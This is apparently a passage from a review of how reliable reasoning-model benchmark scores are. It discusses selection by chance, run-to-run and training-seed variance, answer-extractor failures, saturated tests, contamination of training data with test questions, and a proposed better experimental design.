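$$E[\text{best}] - \mu = c_k\,\sigma, \qquad c_9 \approx 1.5, \quad c_{27} \approx 2.0$$

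where $\mu$ is the recipes' common true score. With a standard deviation of one point, which is roughly what the project's repeated runs suggest, the best of nine identical recipes would look 1.5 points better than it is.

The project's nine ways of sampling and deduplicating science answers scored between 34.2% and 36.2%. The scores of nine identical recipes would typically span about 3 points, so this ranking could be entirely due to chance. The choice of question sources is much better supported, because the best and worst programming sources were 17 points apart and chance explains little of that gap.

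The withheld tests partly correct for this, because lucky choices can't have inflated the final model's scores on them. OpenThinker3-7B led Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-8B, its closest open-data rival, by 0.7 points on the eight guiding benchmarks and by 5.1 points on the four withheld ones. Most of the 5.1-point lead came from the 30 HMMT problems, but there is no sign that selection created it.

But Guha and colleagues ran the withheld tests only on finished models, so the tests can't show whether each choice along the way was right. They also can't correct for the low weight of science in the average used to make those choices, which could have led to a recipe that was better for science being rejected at every step.

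A re-evaluation of published models in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* shows what happens when gains don't survive a new test. This table gives average scores over ten runs, in percent:

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | None (starting model) | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| LIMR | RL | 30.7 | 7.8 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | RL | 28.0 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None (starting model) | 12.3 | 7.3 |
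| s1.1-7B | SFT on traces | 19.0 | 21.0 |
| OpenThinker-7B | SFT on traces | 30.5 | 26.0 |

The two RL models gained 7 to 10 points on the older exam, from 2024, and nothing on the newer one. The student models trained on traces gained at least as much on the newer exam as on the older one, so their improvement was not specific to the 2024 problems.

*A Sober Look* also raises doubts about OpenThinker2-7B, which beat its predecessor by 22.5 points on AIME 2024 but scored 8.7 points lower on OlympiadBench and 6.7 points lower on MATH500. The paper attributes such losses to data chosen to suit particular benchmarks. A scoring fault seems at least as likely, because a model that improved so much on AIME should not get worse on MATH500, which is much easier.

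### Repeating the test

*A Sober Look* reports a standard deviation of 4.8 points between AIME 2024 runs for DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student, with one attempt per problem. Averaging over more attempts reduces this variation about as much as theory predicts. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) found a standard deviation of 2.0 points on AIME 2024 with eight attempts per problem, and *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) found 0.7 to 1.2 points with 32.

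Test settings also affect scores, and averaging does not remove these differences. In *A Sober Look*, changing the temperature moved some scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computers moved them by up to 8 points. The s1.1-7B student scored 22.2% on AIME 2024 with one testing program and 17.7% with another. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, a single small change to the prompt altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases.

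A model's score can vary between runs of the same test even at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable token. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models at this setting on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Across these combinations, the AIME 2024 scores of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student had a standard deviation of 9.2 points, compared with 1.7 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes short answers.

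Rounding causes this variation. Computers usually run these models with 16-bit numbers, and adding such numbers in a different order gives slightly different totals. In one of the paper's examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one setup, while on another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one token differs, the rest of a long trace can differ too. Using 32-bit numbers eliminated the variation on AIME. On MATH500, which has 500 questions, the standard deviation was only about one point even with 16-bit numbers.

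### Repeating the training

Benchmark scores can also vary between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models on reasoning traces in Greek and built five new datasets to try to raise disappointing scores. They then retrained one configuration with different random seeds, which change the order of the examples and the starting values of the added parameters. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 questions. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured.

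The standard deviation of 4.4 points is a rough estimate, because it comes from only three runs, one of which scored badly. If scores are normally distributed, the true value could be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points. The bad run also left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two, so formatting may explain part of its low score.

Other studies found much less variation. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) ran three versions of SFT with three seeds each, and their average reasoning scores had standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.55 points. Each average combined 12 measures, which reduces the effect of a collapse on any one of them. Ren and colleagues' figure of 0.8 points for GPQA Diamond is also low. Developers therefore have to measure the variation for each setup.

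Kirouane and Petrocheilos also calculate how many runs per dataset a reliable comparison needs:

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true difference between two datasets and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. With this many runs, a test at the usual 5% level detects the difference 90% of the time. If $\sigma$ is one point, detecting a 2-point difference takes 6 runs per dataset, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 21. The 1.4-point gain from Stack Exchange questions would take about 11, and Du and colleagues had one. If $\sigma$ is 4.4 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 100.

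A few dozen problems can be enough to detect a large effect. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* tests models on 59 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026, where the margin of error is 13 to 16 points. Further training on ordinary instructions cut the score of the model trained repeatedly on the same solutions from 69.9% to 22.0%, a large enough drop to show that the model had become fragile.

### Correct answers that get no credit

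Models can change rank when a scoring program can't find the final answer in a response. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which leaves out code markers, averaged 45.2% across all 12 of Guha and colleagues' benchmarks, behind QwQ-32B at 64.2%. Without the four programming benchmarks, Phi leads by 66.8% to 65.4%.

The choice of program can also change which training data looks better. Guha and colleagues filtered an earlier dataset for correct answers in two ways, with a language model as judge and with a program called Math-Verify, and trained a student on each version. They then scored both students on MATH500 with two answer extractors:

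| Training data filtered by | Default extractor | Math-Verify extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 84.4 | 89.0 |
| Math-Verify | 55.0 | 82.2 |

The first dataset leads by 29 points with one extractor and by 7 with the other. The student trained on the second dataset evidently solved many problems but wrote the answers in a form that the default extractor couldn't parse.

The paper that introduced OpenThinker3-7B gives two scores for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student on GPQA Diamond. The main comparison lists 33.2%, while an appendix gives 48.8% as the average of 43 runs. Chance can't produce a gap that large on 198 questions, and the paper doesn't explain it. OpenThinker3-7B scored 53.7%, so its lead over this student may be about 5 points rather than the 20.5 given in the abstract.

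These failures matter most in tests of transfer, where a student may keep using the answer format of its training subject. Scores far below chance, such as those of Huan and colleagues' student on HaluEval and Hou and colleagues' student on MMLU-Pro, are easy to spot, but smaller losses from the same cause are harder to spot.

### Tests that have become too easy

Some of Du and colleagues' student models reached 100% on AIME by maj@16 when they could use Python, so the test can't measure any further improvement there. Even by pass@1, their AoPS-only student scored 94.9% on AIME 2025 at high effort with Python, which left at most 5.1 points for the Stack Exchange questions to add.

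Scores can also level off below 100%. On MATH500, the small student OpenThinker3-7B scored 90.0%, about the same as DeepSeek-R1 (89.6%) and QwQ-32B (90.6%), but on JEEBench R1 led it by 92.3% to 72.4%. The default answer extractor probably rejects some correct MATH500 answers, which would explain why strong models score close to 90%. Nvidia reports 95.4% for its Nemotron-Nano-8B, while Guha and colleagues measured 89.0% for the same model.

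Errors in the answer key have the same effect. If a fifth of a test's reference answers were wrong, a perfect model would score about 80%, and a true gain of 5 points would appear as 4. Humanity's Last Exam is especially vulnerable to such errors because few people can check its answers.

### Test questions in the training data

Contamination can enter at several stages, and the first is pretraining. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of a problem statement and checked whether they could write the rest word for word. The table gives the share they completed exactly, in percent:

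| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Qwen models' recall drops to zero on the last two tests, which came out after they did, so the models' training data almost certainly included many of the older problems. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the OpenThoughts students started from an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B.

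Subtracting the starting model's score doesn't fully solve this problem, because training can make a model better at using what it has memorised. Wu and colleagues confirmed that RL with random rewards noticeably raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards reliably improved the score. Some of the MATH500 gain came from the model getting used to the prompt format, but the comparison suggests that recall contributed too. SFT on traces might have a similar effect on older tests.

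Benchmark problems can also reach a model through its fine-tuning data. Forum users discuss contest problems soon after an exam, so a dataset collected from forums can include problems from the exam later used as a test, along with those from older exams. Synthetic problems can contain near copies of benchmark questions if the teacher or question-writing model has seen the benchmark. How much this happens is unknown.

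To keep test questions out of the training data, Guha and colleagues discard a training example if it shares any run of 13 tokens with a test question, or if the two texts are at least 75% similar character by character. They tried this filter on 3,092 contaminated examples of their own, some of them exact copies of test questions and others changed with synonyms, extra context or new formatting. The filter missed 12 of these and wrongly discarded 1.4% of clean examples.

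Filters that look for long runs of shared words easily miss a thoroughly rewritten problem. One version of the 20! question is about fractions, and the other is about factors that share no prime. They have no long run of words in common, but a student model that has learned to solve one can solve the other.

Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data for duplicates of test questions, counting any example that would teach a model to solve a particular question. They used a language model to judge the closest matches and found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces test set. No single published filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.9%.

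The low contamination rates that developers report are therefore weak evidence that their training data is free of test questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports matches in at most 0.026% of documents in any part of its training data, with the highest rate in the reasoning examples for SFT. It also reports that its filter can't find paraphrased or translated questions.

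Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test question. When they added rewritten MuSR problems at that rate for each problem, final accuracy on the unseen half of MuSR was 10 to 11 points higher than for models trained without them. But they duplicated 125 problems at once, so MuSR problems made up 5% of the training data. A typical dataset might contain much less of any one benchmark, in which case the effect would probably be smaller.

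Outsiders who can't see the training data can test the student with Zhang and colleagues' detector, which looks for unusual confidence in the first 300 tokens of a response. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unseen questions, it flagged 47% of those the student had trained on. That is too few to establish whether any single question was in the training data, but the detector could show that a whole exam was. If all 30 AIME problems were in the data, it would flag about 14, compared with fewer than one if none were. It does much worse on paraphrased questions, which is also the main weakness of text filters.

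### A better experiment

An experiment on varied data could avoid most of these problems. Researchers would start from a model with public pretraining data, such as Olmo 3, and train one copy on a narrow set of questions and another on a varied set. Both sets would have the same teacher, number of examples and total number of tokens. Five or more training runs per set would show how much scores vary by chance.

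The tests should change one thing at a time. A program could take a common set of problems and generate versions with more steps, with different wording, or about a different subject with the necessary facts supplied. Mathematicians would check a sample of the answers. The tests should compare how much accuracy each student loses between the original and changed versions, since a student that is better at everything would otherwise look more robust. Generating the problems after the training data is final would keep copies of them out of that data, and a search of the pretraining data would show how often each type of problem already appeared there.

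Before training, the researchers should publish the tests, the scoring program, the token limit and the comparison that will decide the question. They should also have people read a sample of the responses marked wrong, to catch correct answers the program missed.

The analysis should compare the two datasets question by question. Wang finds that on many benchmarks the paired standard error is close to that of a single model's score, which is about 1.6 points for 1,000 questions at 50% accuracy with one attempt each. Most of that error usually comes from chance in the responses, and averaging over repeated attempts removes it. Wang's results for MATH500 suggest that about 0.7 points would remain. If so, and if training runs vary by one point, five runs per dataset would bring the total standard error to about 1 point. The experiment could then reliably detect a difference of about 3 points.

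Recent studies have carried out most of these parts separately:

| Part of the design | Studies that include it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Several training runs | Kirouane and Petrocheilos; *Beyond Distribution Matching*; Ren and colleagues | Three runs each |
| Changes of a known kind | Lin and colleagues; Golikov and colleagues | Puzzles, or disguises unlike ordinary rewording |
| Tests or predictions fixed in advance | Guha and colleagues; *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* | Familiar contests, or no comparison of question sources |
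| Public pretraining data | Spiesberger and colleagues; Kopiczko and colleagues | Neither compares narrow with varied questions |

Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test in Olmo 3's public RL data. The Olmo team had reported scores on that benchmark, and has since fixed the error. Nobody outside the team could have found it this way if the training data had been private.
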